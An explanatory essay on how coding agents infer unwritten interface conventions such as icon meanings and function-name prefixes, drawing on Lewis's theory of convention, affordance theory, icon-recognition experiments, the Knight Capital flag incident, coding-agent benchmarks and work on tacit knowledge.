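# How AI agents infer unstated interface conventions

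## What an unstated interface convention is

An unstated interface convention is a meaning that a program's users or developers attach to an icon, colour, name or prefix without writing it down. People learn these meanings by using the software and reading its code, and they seldom notice them until somebody breaks one. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its change history), edits its files and runs its tests. It has to learn these conventions too, because its changes must follow them even though the short request it starts from leaves them out.

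In an invented product for managing customer records, a box icon archives an item, which the user can later restore, and a bin icon deletes it permanently. Functions whose names begin with `get_` read something already in memory, and those beginning with `fetch_` call a server over the network. No document records either pattern. A colleague asks a coding agent to "add a remove button". The agent must choose an icon and name a new function that loads the item's current state before removing it. If the agent uses the bin for an action that only archives, users will avoid a harmless button. If it uses the box for an action that deletes, some users will lose records they expected to restore. If it gives a network call the name `get_record`, the code will run correctly, but the next developer may assume it reads from memory and call it a thousand times inside a loop.

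### Lewis's definition

The standard philosophical account of convention comes from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), which the philosophical note *Convention for One* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and have more than one way of doing so. Drivers want to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, and care much less which side it is. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives, a regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when:

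1. everyone conforms to R;
2. everyone expects the others to conform to R;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants general conformity to R, given that all the others, or all but one, conform;
5. everyone would want general conformity to some rival regularity R′ instead, if all or all but one conformed to that.

Nobody can follow both R and R′ at once. The five conditions must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Lewis also allowed occasional exceptions.

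The fifth condition matters most for software. The team in the example could have used `fetch_` for memory and `get_` for the network and lost nothing, provided everybody did the same. Lewis's signalling game shows why. A sender observes some state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal has to act. Here the author of a function knows whether it calls the network, while the reader sees a name and decides whether to call the function freely or to guard against delay and failure. Suppose each of them scores 1 when the reader's decision suits the function and 0 when it does not:

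| | Reader takes `fetch_` to mean network | Reader takes `get_` to mean network |
|---|---|---|
| Author uses `fetch_` for network | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Author uses `get_` for network | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two of the four cells work equally well. An agent new to the team can name its functions with perfect consistency and still land in a cell that doesn't work, because it is using a mapping from other codebases. To choose correctly, it needs to know which mapping this team uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* explains that Lewis treated a language as a function from sentences to meanings that a community adopts by convention. The product's icons and prefixes form a very small language of that sort.

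Companies differ on whether "delete" and "remove" should have separate icons. Carbon Design System's *Common actions*, part of IBM's guidance for its own products, uses a trash can for "delete", which destroys an object, and a subtract icon for "remove", which takes an object off a list without destroying it. A guideline from the software company SAP uses one icon for both because the object vanishes from the screen either way, and relies on confirmation messages to mark the dangerous cases. A user who knows one scheme could misread the other.

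Some critics of Lewis hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, and icons support this view. A bin looks like a place to throw things away, so a team that used a bin icon for archiving would go against users' expectations (affordance theory covers how far a control's appearance reveals its function). There is little comparable reason to prefer `fetch_` over `get_`. The more arbitrary a convention is, the less an agent can guess it from general knowledge and the more the agent depends on local evidence.

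The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews two further objections that bear on what that evidence looks like. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as an isolated society might believe its language is the only possible one. A developer who has worked on only one codebase may likewise think that `get_` simply means reading from memory, and never think to mention it to an agent. Margaret Gilbert argued that conventions concern what people ought to do as well as what they do. A circle of friends can therefore have a convention of sending thank-you notes even if few of them still send any. If Gilbert is right, a repository full of old violations may still have a convention that its reviewers would enforce, and an agent that only counted examples would miss it.

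For software, the core of Lewis's account is enough. A convention is a regular way of using a symbol, label or pattern that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another way would have worked as well. The "others" may be the same person at a later date. *Convention for One* gives the case of Kate, who tips over her medicine bottle at night to signal to herself that she has taken her pill, and could just as easily have used the opposite signal. Andrei Marmor had denied that such cases are possible, on the grounds that nobody is ignorant of their own past behaviour. The reply is that memory is often less dependable than a signal. Programmers can likewise forget what they meant in their own old code, so a codebase with a single author can have conventions in the full sense, though they may be less stable because only one person has to change their mind.

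### Constraints, language rules and written policy

Many regularities in software are not conventions. For example, a call to a distant server takes longer than a read from memory and can fail, whatever the call is named. This is a physical constraint that developers cannot change by agreement.

Programming languages add rules of their own. In Go, the compiler makes a name visible outside its package only if its first letter is a capital. Leaving "Get" out of the name of a function that returns a field is only custom. The *Names* chapter of Google's *Effective Go* calls the prefix "neither idiomatic nor necessary", but a program that includes it runs just the same. An early version of the guide comes close to Lewis on formatting, saying that people can adapt to different styles but that what matters most is that everyone uses the same one. It also advises programmers to pick up most of the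 local style by reading existing programs, which a coding agent has to do too.

Written policy often begins as convention. Open Policy Agent's *avoid-get-and-list-prefix* describes a check in a linter (a program that looks for style faults) that flags names beginning with `get_`. Each team can set the check to raise an error, give a warning or report nothing. On its *Delete* page, GitHub tells designers to write "Remove" when the thing still exists elsewhere and "Delete" when the action destroys it permanently. Once a rule is written down, the agent's job is to find and follow it. The benchmark *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests only that job, because it takes every rule verbatim from a project's contribution documents.

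### Requirements that the request leaves out

An implicit requirement is anything the result must satisfy that the request does not state, even if it is written elsewhere, such as in the repository's documents. The implicit requirements that govern a piece of work make up its tacit specification. "Tacit" here means only that the requirements are not in the request, whether or not anyone could put them into words.

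Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, estimated how many such requirements an ordinary task has. They interviewed ten experienced engineers about the information they need before starting a task, and used the answers to define six categories. For 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java repositories, a language model then compared the original request with the developers' discussion and finished change to extract points the request had left implicit, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. One request was to stop the import of tab-separated files from wrongly stripping spaces, but it didn't mention that the import of comma-separated files had to stay the same. The average task had 4.53 implicit points, of which 0.47, or about a tenth, concerned code structure and naming conventions. This probably undercounts conventions, since a developer who follows one without comment leaves little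 for an annotator to notice.

Functional tests, which automatically check that software behaves as requested, also tend to miss conventions. `get_record` would pass every such test. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, describe an agent that extended a feature of Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. Its change passed all 171 functional checks but lacked the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires and the task description did not mention. The changelog rule is an example of a repository norm, which is a requirement, recommendation or established practice that governs changes to one codebase.

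Some norms are not conventions. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units language models process, repairs certain irregular characters before encoding, and a comment in the code explains why. An agent added a second route to the encoder without the repair, and its code passed 18 functional checks. The norm of repairing these characters is hardly arbitrary, because text containing them needs the repair whatever other developers expect.

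Teams can record interface conventions where an agent will find them. An instruction file, usually with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a text file that tells coding agents how to work in a repository. A design system, such as Carbon, is an organisation's shared set of interface components, named style values and rules for using them. Each named style value is a design token, such as a colour called "danger" that developers use in place of the raw colour code. In Soracom's *Delete or Remove terminology*, any button with the `--icon-delete` icon automatically takes on the `--alert` colour style when the pointer passes over it. An agent can learn more from those names than from the raw code for red.

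### Inferring a convention and carrying it out

An agent may fail to work out that the box means "archive", or it may know this, draw the box, and still connect it to the function that deletes. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separated these failures in an experiment on agents that take over a project midway. Six combinations of model and agent software each attempted 37 requests. A request counted as complete if the project still built, the requested change passed its test and earlier constraints survived. With the full conversation history to read, the agents completed 4.95% of requests on average (just under two of the 37). Given a correct statement of the requirements, they completed 8.11% (three of the 37). In this second condition, nearly all the projects built and 91% preserved the earlier constraints, but the requested change passed its test only 9% of the time.

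Those requirements came from long project conversations, and each agent had one attempt at each request, so the numbers are a poor guide to conventions about icons and prefixes, which are usually easier to follow than to infer. But the numbers do show that failing the final test is weak evidence that an agent failed to infer the requirement.

A recoverable requirement is an implicit requirement that the agent can work out from evidence it can access, such as the code, its history or the existing screens. If the repository has a dozen network functions and all of them begin with `fetch_`, the prefix is recoverable. What the colleague meant by "remove" may not be recoverable. GitHub and Carbon both use the word for things that continue to exist, but the colleague may have read neither and may want the record deleted. If no earlier message or comparable screen settles the matter, the agent has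 to ask.

Researchers who build tests for agents have to draw this line to be fair. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents look for bugs without a bug report, and a bug counts only if the repository establishes the expected behaviour or the failure would be wrong anywhere, like a crash or an infinite loop. Documentation counts as evidence, and other code in the repository or an outside definition it refers to can count too. *RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted requirements by how directly an agent can obtain them. Of 539 requirements in 90 coding tasks, the requests stated 90, the request or standard domain knowledge implied 164, and 285 typically came to light only when an agent inspected the task's materials or tried things out. An agent can rely on standard knowledge to tell that a bin means deletion, but it would typically have to inspect this codebase or try things out to learn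 that `fetch_` means the network.

Evidence can also support a requirement in general but not in detail. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), annotators recorded separately whether earlier information supported the general direction of a later requirement and whether it supported the exact behaviour under test. If every deletion in the invented product opens a confirmation box, the repository supports adding a box for a new delete button, but perhaps not the box's exact wording.

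Benchmark tasks sometimes depend on conventions that an agent cannot recover. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classed 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE as underspecified, meaning that the prompt omits a requirement and most models that otherwise pass the task miss it. One prompt relied on a flag for whether a display "is following the end" of its text but never defined what that means. The criterion is rough, because models with similar training may all overlook something that a careful reader of the repository would have found.

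When the evidence isn't enough to infer a convention, the agent should ask, and some tests let it. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives the agent an incomplete request, a set of files and a simulated client who has the missing information. In a larger set of 349 requests, Wang and colleagues judged that an agent could proceed with the available information on 312 and should ask a question first on 37.

### Knight Capital

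On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after one of its servers responded to a software flag according to the flag's old meaning. The flag was a yes-or-no setting that switched on a piece of code. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order to which Knight consented without admitting or denying the findings.

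Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. A flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. Knight's developers later wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start in August 2012. They reused the flag to activate the new code, intending to delete Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

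When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with a net $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and a net $3.15 billion of short positions. In one attempted fix, its staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made things worse by restoring the flag's old meaning there too.

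Any unused flag would have worked, so the flag's meaning was arbitrary in Lewis's sense. The trouble began when the sender switched to a new meaning for the flag and one receiver did not. The size of the loss also had other causes, including the counter that no longer worked and inadequate controls on what left the router. The SEC pursued Knight over its controls, in what it called its first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013), and Knight settled for $12 million. Knight staff could also have worked out the flag's old meaning that morning. Before trading opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

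## Affordance theory and tests of how people and agents read controls

People can guess what a bin icon does more easily than what `fetch_` means. Affordance theory is the main attempt to explain how much people can tell about an object's use by looking at it. It began in the psychology of vision, and software designers adopted it around 1990. People have to learn whatever they can't work out from a control's appearance, so an agent that builds controls needs to know what its users have learned.

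### Gibson, Gaver and Norman

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance". In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a given actor, so it depends on both. A step a metre high affords climbing to most adults but not to a crawling baby. An affordance exists even if nobody notices it. Gaver's *Technology Affordances* (1991) gives the example of a pit hidden under brush, which still affords falling.

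People can see some affordances accurately. Gaver cites an experiment by Warren in which people judged by eye how climbable staircases were. The effort of climbing depends on the height of the steps and the length of the climber's legs, and people's judgements closely matched this relationship.

Gaver separated the affordance from the information about it. This gives four cases, which are easy to illustrate from software:

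| | The action is possible | The action is not possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Something suggests it** | Perceptible affordance: a raised button that responds to a click | False affordance: a raised button that does nothing |
| **Nothing suggests it** | Hidden affordance: a row that opens when the user double-clicks it | Correct rejection: a blank margin that ignores clicks |

One of Gaver's cases shows how hard it can be to tell a missing cue from a missing convention. MacLean and colleagues gave non-technical users on-screen buttons that they could move and edit as well as press. The users pressed them readily but did not think of changing them. MacLean's group concluded that people needed a "tailoring culture", in which users would support one another in adapting their software. Gaver instead pointed to how the buttons were drawn. They looked like solid objects standing out from the screen,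 which suggests pressing but gives no hint of parts to rearrange. On his view, a better drawing might have helped.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word "affordance" into design with *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), which argued that an object's appearance can give people clues about how to use it, even if they have never seen it before. Designers adopted the term widely, and many came to use it for any graphic that hinted at an action. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) took some of the blame for this and explained that the book was about perceived affordances, the actions that a user believes are possible. Real affordances hardly vary on a computer, because anyone with a mouse can click on any pixel, whether or not anything happens. A designer who draws a button is communicating through a symbol, not adding the ability to click,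 and the symbol works "only if it follows a convention understood by the user".

Norman counted the scroll bar among these conventions. In the design of the time, the user dragged a box downwards and the text moved up. Other methods would have worked equally well, which is close to Lewis's test for a convention. Gaver had described the same control as something that users could discover. On the Macintosh, the scroll box looked like a thing to grab, and a user who grabbed it was likely to move it and see that it could slide. Gaver called this a sequential affordance, because acting on one affordance reveals the next. In Smalltalk-80, another graphical system, users could not grab the scroll bar and instead had to move the pointer over it until the pointer turned into an arrow, then press a mouse button. The two accounts are compatible, because the Macintosh design was one of several that users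 could have learned, and it was easier to learn by trial than the Smalltalk-80 design. An agent that can run a program can also learn by trial, by clicking the box icon on a test record and seeing where the record goes.

Norman also distinguished conventions from physical and logical constraints. A physical constraint is that the pointer cannot leave the screen. A logical constraint lets a user whose instructions mention five items, but who sees only four, reason that the fifth is further down the page. An agent could handle both without knowing anything about the product's users. Norman thought that argument and theory were no help with conventions, and that designers had to watch real users at work.

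In *Signifiers, not affordances*, Norman (2008) proposed "signifier" as a better word than "affordance" for what designers add to a screen. The term covers any perceivable cue that people can interpret meaningfully, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. In interface design, a signifier shows the actor what can be done and where. Norman's example of an accidental signifier is a crowd on a railway platform, from which an arriving passenger can infer that the train has not yet left.

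Gaver, following Gibson, thought that culture and experience affect which affordances people notice but are not part of the affordance itself. Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) proposed including culture in the definition, treating the affordances of technology as culturally mediated possibilities for action. Their definition fits software well, since almost nothing on a screen would be usable without some shared culture. But Gaver's narrower definition is more useful for an agent because it separates whether a control works from whether people will understand it, which require different evidence.

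### A door plate, a link and a floppy disk

People need very little learning to use a flat plate on a door, because a hand can push it but can't grip it to pull. Gaver contrasts the plate with a thin vertical handle, which puts the hand and arm in a good position to pull. But neither fitting shows whether the door is locked.

A reader can see a link's underline and perhaps a change of colour, but neither makes clicking possible. The reader has to learn that an underline on a web page means "click here to go somewhere else", since in a printed book it might mark emphasis. The pointer's change from an arrow to a hand over the link is a second learned sign, which Norman used as an example of a convention that people mistake for an affordance. Anyone who knows the language can read the words in the link to see where it leads.

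The "save" icon is a picture of a floppy disk, which was a reasonable hint when people saved their work on floppy disks. The icon is still used even though the disks have nearly vanished. *Anachronism by Design* (Ali, McAweeney and Wobbrock, 2021) reproduces a tweet by someone who was holding a real disk when a child asked whether he had 3D-printed the save icon.

To test how much the lost resemblance matters, they collected icons for 39 functions from Windows 10 and Mac OS X, all showing objects that people use less than they once did, and recruited 30 university students aged 18 to 22. The students correctly identified 31 of the 39 functions. Only 16 of the objects had been used by all 30 students. One object, the magnifying glass, stood for two functions, so those 16 objects account for at most 17 icons. At least 14 of the icons the students identified therefore showed an object that at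 least one of them had never used. This is weak evidence, because an object counted even if only one student had never used it, and students at one university are a narrow sample. It does suggest that people can learn an icon's meaning directly from software.

The students had also drawn their own icons from descriptions of the functions. About half of their 3,590 sketches showed the old objects, and their first sketch for a function was more likely to do so than their later ones. Many young people evidently start from the sign they already know when asked for the best sign for an action. The students misidentified eight of the existing icons, and for five of those functions their sketches yielded a better design, which a separate group of 60 people recruited online identified correctly.

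### Experiments on stoves and icons

Someone using a stove with four burners in a square and four knobs in a row faces a small version of the agent's problem. Nothing about a knob shows which burner it controls, and a manufacturer could connect the four knobs to the four burners in 24 ways. Researchers have studied this arrangement since Chapanis and Lindenbaum's 1959 experiment.

*Control-Display Relationships on the Four-Burner Range* (1978) reports a survey of 222 people about which knob they expected to control which burner. Of these, 98% expected the knobs on the right to control the burners on the right, and likewise on the left, a rule that leaves four of the 24 possible arrangements. Respondents disagreed about the rest, with at least four common expectations and no clear favourite. The researchers also examined 49 models on sale and found five arrangements. The most common one broke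 the left-right rule and no respondent had chosen it, so anyone relying on public expectations would have misread it.

People's preferences were also an imperfect guide to their performance. El-Sherbeeny (2024), in *Chapter 10. Human Control of Systems*, a set of university course slides, gives the shares from a 1978 study by Shinar: 31% of people chose one arrangement and 25% another, but the less popular one led to fewer errors. The slides also summarise an experiment from 1987 in which researchers drew lines on the stove top from each knob to its burner:

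| Arrangement | Errors | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Burners offset, so that each lines up with its knob | 0 | 917 ms |
| Burners in a square, full connecting lines | 0 | 980 ms |
| Burners in a square, partial connecting lines | 0 | 997 ms |
| Burners in a square, no lines | 6–9% | slowest |

Offsetting the burners and adding lines each removed the errors. Offset burners let people see from the layout which knob goes with which burner, while the lines add a signifier without changing the layout. Either way, users no longer have to know the manufacturer's convention, much as they don't have to know what a box icon means when the word "Archive" is beside it.

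Arbitrary mappings can also differ in how easy they are to use. In *Tests of Ten Control-Display Linkages*, Chapanis and Mankin (1981) used a single panel with four lights in a square and a column of four buttons to the right. They rewired the panel to change which button went with which light, so it always looked the same. Eighty men took part, eight for each of ten mappings, and each responded to 96 lights in a row by pressing the appropriate button. One mapping produced both the fastest responses and the fewest errors. The result applies only to panels with that layout, but it qualifies the idea that a community could just as well have settled on any other convention, because some alternatives would have led to more mistakes.

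Research on icons and labels supports the same conclusion as the example of the lines on the stove. In Whitten and Brems's case study, *Learning and Preference for Icon-Based Interface*, people learned the icons easily but preferred words, or icons with labels, to icons alone. McDougall and colleagues found in 2000 that people did better with concrete icons than with abstract ones, but that the gap shrank as they used the icons more. Experienced users may therefore be happy with an icon that newcomers find meaningless, and a team of experienced users would have difficulty noticing the problem.

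How well people recognize an icon without help depends partly on the picture used. Koutsourelakis and Chorianopoulos (2010), in *Unaided Icon Recognition in Mobile Phones*, showed 52 young users 25 icons from five handsets and found that recognition differed significantly between icons for the same feature.

Recognition also varies between countries. Dick and Auer (2007), in *When Does a Difference Make a Difference?*, tested icons from a real product online with 135 people in China, the United States and Germany. The Chinese participants recognised significantly fewer. Zender and Cassedy, in *(mis)understanding*, tested 54 supposedly universal medical icons in rural Tanzania and the United States, and found that most did not work across the two cultures. They suspected that unfamiliar medicine might explain some failures as well as unfamiliar culture, so they tested people with ordinary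 and with advanced medical knowledge in both places. A person who misreads an icon may know the convention but not the subject.

These results limit how far an agent can rely on general knowledge about icons. A model may predict fairly well what most people take an icon to mean, but what matters is how the users of one product read it. If those users are nurses in Tanzania, an average over everyone who has written about icons could be wrong.

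### Grudin's case against consistency

Jonathan Grudin argued in 1989 that using each sign in the same way everywhere is a poor rule, though it seems an obvious one if users have to learn what signs mean. His summary of the case appears in *consistency*, which Norman (1989) posted to an online discussion group.

Grudin's first difficulty was that a design can be consistent in many ways. A designer abbreviating two dozen commands could consistently cut every name short, drop the vowels, or use a single letter for each. Any of these could be best, depending on the users' tasks.

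Consistency can also make a design worse. A proposed international standard would have placed the arithmetic keys along the top of the numeric keypad in the order plus, minus, times, divide, because people learn them in that order. But the keys people press most are usually zero, Enter and plus, and the proposal put plus as far as possible from the other two. Grudin preferred the usual layout, with plus just above Enter, because of how hands move. He also called that layout "more standard", so many users would have known it already. This makes the example less clear-cut, because both hand movement and convention favoured the usual layout.

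The argument that matters most for coding agents is Grudin's observation that developers like an interface to mirror the way they built the software, even when users see their work differently. He added that a good consultant spends much of the time arguing against this. In the customer-records product, archiving and deleting might both call one function, `remove(item, permanent)`, with `permanent` set to true or false. An agent that has read the code could reasonably conclude that they are two forms of one action and give them the same icon. The interface would then match the code, but the icons would no longer help users avoid deleting a record they meant to archive.

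Norman accepted the examples but drew a milder conclusion. He argued that consistency is one of several design rules, and that designers need priorities because the rules sometimes conflict. On this view, the keypad shows that speed and accuracy can outweigh consistency, but consistency still matters when nothing stronger opposes it. Grudin also allowed that "be consistent" is a good rule of thumb for people who know little about their users and how those users work. A coding agent given a one-line request usually knows just as little about its users.

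*Consistency vs. Multiplicity in Interface Design* reports that people who learned one consistent interface did better at first than people who learned three. After extended use, the second group did better because they had learned to pick the interface that suited each task. Consistency seems to help most while people are learning, so there is more reason to require it in a product with many new or occasional users than in one that specialists use all day.

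None of this supports an agent breaking a convention on its own initiative. Grudin proposed studying users and their work closely as the alternative to consistency. If an agent hasn't done that and replaces the box icon on one screen with a clearer picture, the product ends up with two icons for archiving.

### What agents read: the Affora study

People in these experiments looked at the thing they were using, but a software agent may receive something different. Gao (2026), in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, studied computer-use agents, which are models that operate software through the interface made for people. Gao's design system, Affora, is based on a distinction between an interface's painted and declared layers. The painted layer is the visible design, such as colour, shape and spacing. The declared layer is the information about controls, names, choices and current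 state that software can recover from the page.

The two layers can disagree. In HTML, a programmer can declare a button with the `<button>` element, but can also style a `<div>`, a general-purpose container, to look the same and respond to clicks. A person sees two identical buttons, while an agent that receives a list of declared controls may find only the first. The affordance of the `<div>` is then hidden from the agent, in Gaver's sense.

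Gao first compared sixty interactive components, such as menus, sliders and date pickers, in plain HTML and in eight widely used libraries of ready-made controls, using the same tasks throughout. With a mid-tier model, agents succeeded 91% of the time on plain HTML and between 68.3% and 86.7% on the libraries. Failures clustered where choices appeared only after a click, where software could not easily recover a control's role or state, or where the page barely recorded the result of an action. Some controls were hard in every version, including the slider, which agents operated successfully in 3 of 27 attempts across all nine versions and only once in plain HTML.

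A repair experiment by Gao gives better evidence about the cause because it changed the declared layer step by step. The success rate started at 43%. Correcting the declared roles and names raised it to 67%, and also exposing the available choices and current state raised it to 90%. Correct labels were therefore only part of the remedy, since agents also needed to find the options without having to open anything.

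Gao then held the declared layer fixed and changed the appearance. Across sixteen visual themes and six layouts, agents that read the page's structure completed 99.5% of tasks, the same as with native controls. Agents that worked from images completed 92%, compared with 94% with native controls. Gao also varied one visual property at a time over five steps, from contradicting familiar conventions to reinforcing them. Completion stayed between 98.7% and 99.8% and did not steadily improve as the cues became more conventional.

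Visual conventions may still matter to agents, because in that last test the agent received screenshots with the possible targets already marked. People rely on raised edges, underlines and colour largely to decide which parts of a picture respond to a click, and the marks gave the agent that information. An agent that works from raw pixels has to find the targets itself, and it might well miss a button that looks like ordinary text. Gao makes this reservation too. The tasks were also so easy for the agent that reinforcing cues could hardly improve its performance. And because the names and other declared information stayed the same, the test could not show what happens when a familiar sign has an unfamiliar meaning.

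Labels had larger effects in applications that other people had built. In one administrative tool, Gao sorted the tasks by whether the target was already visible, behind a label that predicted it, or behind a label that did not. Agents found 23% of the targets behind unhelpful labels, and 64% after Gao rewrote the interface to follow Affora's rules. Success fell from 79% to 74% where the labels were predictive, and from 93% to 90% where the target was already visible. So the rewrite helped only where agents' ordinary expectations about words had led them to the wrong place.

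Agents could also learn what they needed from a separate explanation. They succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts with the original interfaces and in all 60 with Affora's version. They also succeeded in all 60 with the original interfaces and a text file of guidance. Adding standard accessibility labels and structured data did not help, with 45 successes. At least for these tasks, a team could have provided written guidance instead of changing its interface.

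Affora's rules did not cover everything. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, agents earned full marks in 9 of 117 attempts with or without the published rules. The site hid its option buttons in a way that Gao had not anticipated, and adding a rule for that pattern raised the figure to 80 of 117. The rules worked only for patterns that Gao had already met. An agent with a written style guide has much the same problem when it meets a local convention that the guide omits.

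Gao's findings on consistency partly support Grudin. Consistency helped agents when they had to carry a mapping from one screen to the next, and mattered less when they read each screen afresh. Gao lists "one glyph per function" as a principle with a measured effect, but a stable meaning for each colour only as a proposal.

All of these results come from one independent researcher, Gao, who designed Affora, wrote the test software and built many of the interfaces. The models were small or mid-tier and ran at a low reasoning setting, so stronger ones might cope better with the component libraries. Gao tested no human users. The repair sequence is the most persuasive result, since Gao changed the interface in stages and success rose each time. The exact ranking of the libraries is less reliable because there were only three attempts at each component in each version.

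### What remains for an agent to learn from users

A coding agent usually has better access to the declared layer than the agents in Gao's tests, because it can read the source. The agent can read the box icon's meaning directly if the archive button in the customer-records product has the declared name "Archive", but not if the code contains only a file called `box.svg`.

Affordance theory suggests some checks that an agent can make by inspection or by running the program. The agent can check that every control that looks active does something, that every important action has a visible sign, and that each control's declared name matches its effect. These checks would catch a remove button that nobody had connected to a function, but not a bin icon on a working archive button with the declared name "Archive".

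Testing the finished screen with another agent might not catch the problem either. Gao's agents did almost equally well when the visual cues contradicted convention, because they had other information to rely on. An agent that reads the declared name "Archive" could complete the task and report success even if people who saw the bin icon avoided the button.

To choose the right icon, the agent needs to know what a bin and a box mean to this product's users. Norman's advice was to watch them, which a coding agent can rarely do. His later essay suggests a substitute: when other people are absent, we can still learn how to behave from the trails they have left, like paths worn across a park. Existing screens, old changes and complaints from confused users are such trails. Most are accidental signifiers, and their reliability varies, as in Norman's example of a railway platform. In a small town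 with a few trains a day, an empty platform is good evidence that the train has gone, but it is poor evidence at a busy station where many trains share the track. A dozen archive buttons with the same box icon are good evidence of what the box means to users if one team built the product. If several teams built it, the agent also needs to find out which team's buttons they are.

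## Can a tacit convention be learned from examples? Arguments and a formal model

Philosophers have raised two doubts about learning conventions from the traces people leave in software. First, people know things they cannot put into words, so some of a team's knowledge may never reach the code in a form an outsider can read. Second, any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so an agent could study every function in a repository and still infer the wrong convention. Neither doubt rules out learning a convention from examples. A simple probability model can estimate how far a set of examples should convince an agent and when the agent should ask someone instead.

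### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among thousands, but can rarely say how. Polanyi was mainly interested in science, where researchers rely on skills they learned by practice and do not describe in their papers.

Sometimes another person can put such knowledge into words. In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita began developing a home bread-making machine and had trouble mechanising the kneading. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, became an apprentice to a hotel baker who was reputed to make the best bread in Osaka. After a period of imitation and practice, Tanaka noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it, and the engineers eventually built a machine that did the same. Tanaka learned this by watching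 the baker's hands and might never have learned it from the finished loaves. A coding agent mostly sees finished code, and not how people wrote it.

The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but have not, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or assume everyone already has it. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, belongs to the body and brain. Riders cannot explain how they balance, although scientists in principle could. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules for using a language, belongs to a society, and Collins thought that nobody knows how to make it explicit.

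Most interface conventions are relational. Any member of the invented team could write down "Functions that call the network begin with `fetch_`", but nobody has because they all know it. The somatic kind plays a small part, for example when a practised user's hand goes to where the archive button has always been. If an agent moves the button, this user will reach for the wrong place, even if the agent keeps the right icon.

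People use collective knowledge when they apply a convention to a case that nobody planned for. Suppose a new function looks for a record in memory and calls the network only if the record is missing. Experienced members of the team may agree at once on a name for the function without being able to cite a rule. They draw on their sense of what the prefixes are for and which past exceptions caused trouble.

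A learner that has only traces is therefore well suited to learning relational knowledge, because the missing sentence describes a pattern in the traces. It is less suited to learning collective knowledge, because traces record how people judged old cases, not how they would judge a new one. Collins found that even a careful written record can leave out a great deal. Western laboratories struggled for years to repeat a Moscow team's measurements on sapphire crystals and began to doubt the results. They regained trust in the results only when Russian and Western scientists made the measurements together.

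Language models are a problem for the strictest version of this view. They learned to use language fluently from text, without living in the communities that wrote it. But they learned from an enormous number of examples, and one repository may have only eight network functions. An agent may know well what programmers generally mean by `fetch_` but have almost no evidence of how this team views the borderline cases.

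### Unwritten and inexpressible knowledge

Requirements engineers, whose work is to find out what a system has to do, meet the same problem in interviews with customers. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking Tacit Knowledge for Requirements Engineering*, thought that Collins's three kinds gave these engineers little practical help. They proposed four yes-or-no properties of a piece of information, *k*, instead:

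- *k* is accessible to a person who has demonstrably used it in reasoning or acting;
- *k* is expressible by a person who could put it into a document;
- *k* is articulated once somebody has put it into a document;
- *k* is relevant if the project needs it to reach its goal.

Polanyi's idea then becomes

tacit(*k*) = accessible(*k*) and not expressible(*k*),

while the unrecorded knowledge that an organisation would like to capture is

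relevant(*k*) and not articulated(*k*).

The `fetch_` rule fits the second formula but not the first. A tacit specification can contain both sorts of knowledge.

The difference changes what the agent should do. Gervasi and colleagues recommend asking more questions when customers could express something but haven't, and finding another medium, such as a video of people at work, when they can't. They treat expressibility as partly a matter of effort. A customer who can't describe the colour she wants could spend a year studying colour measurement and then specify it exactly, but that would take too long for any project. An agent could instead show her six reds and let her point to one.

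People can also believe that they share knowledge when they do not. Two developers told Gervasi and colleagues about a written request for "multiple plug-in windows". One thought it meant several windows for each plug-in, and the other thought it meant several plug-ins with one window each. Neither had noticed a problem.

Asking does not always work, because people leave information unstated for different reasons. *Unknown knowns* (2011), a short conference paper, describes four kinds of customer: those who keep quiet for their own advantage, those who don't realise that the information is valuable, those who try to express it and fail, and those who don't know that they have it. A direct question about prefixes would probably work on a colleague who had never thought them worth mentioning, but it would help less with one who chose names by feel.

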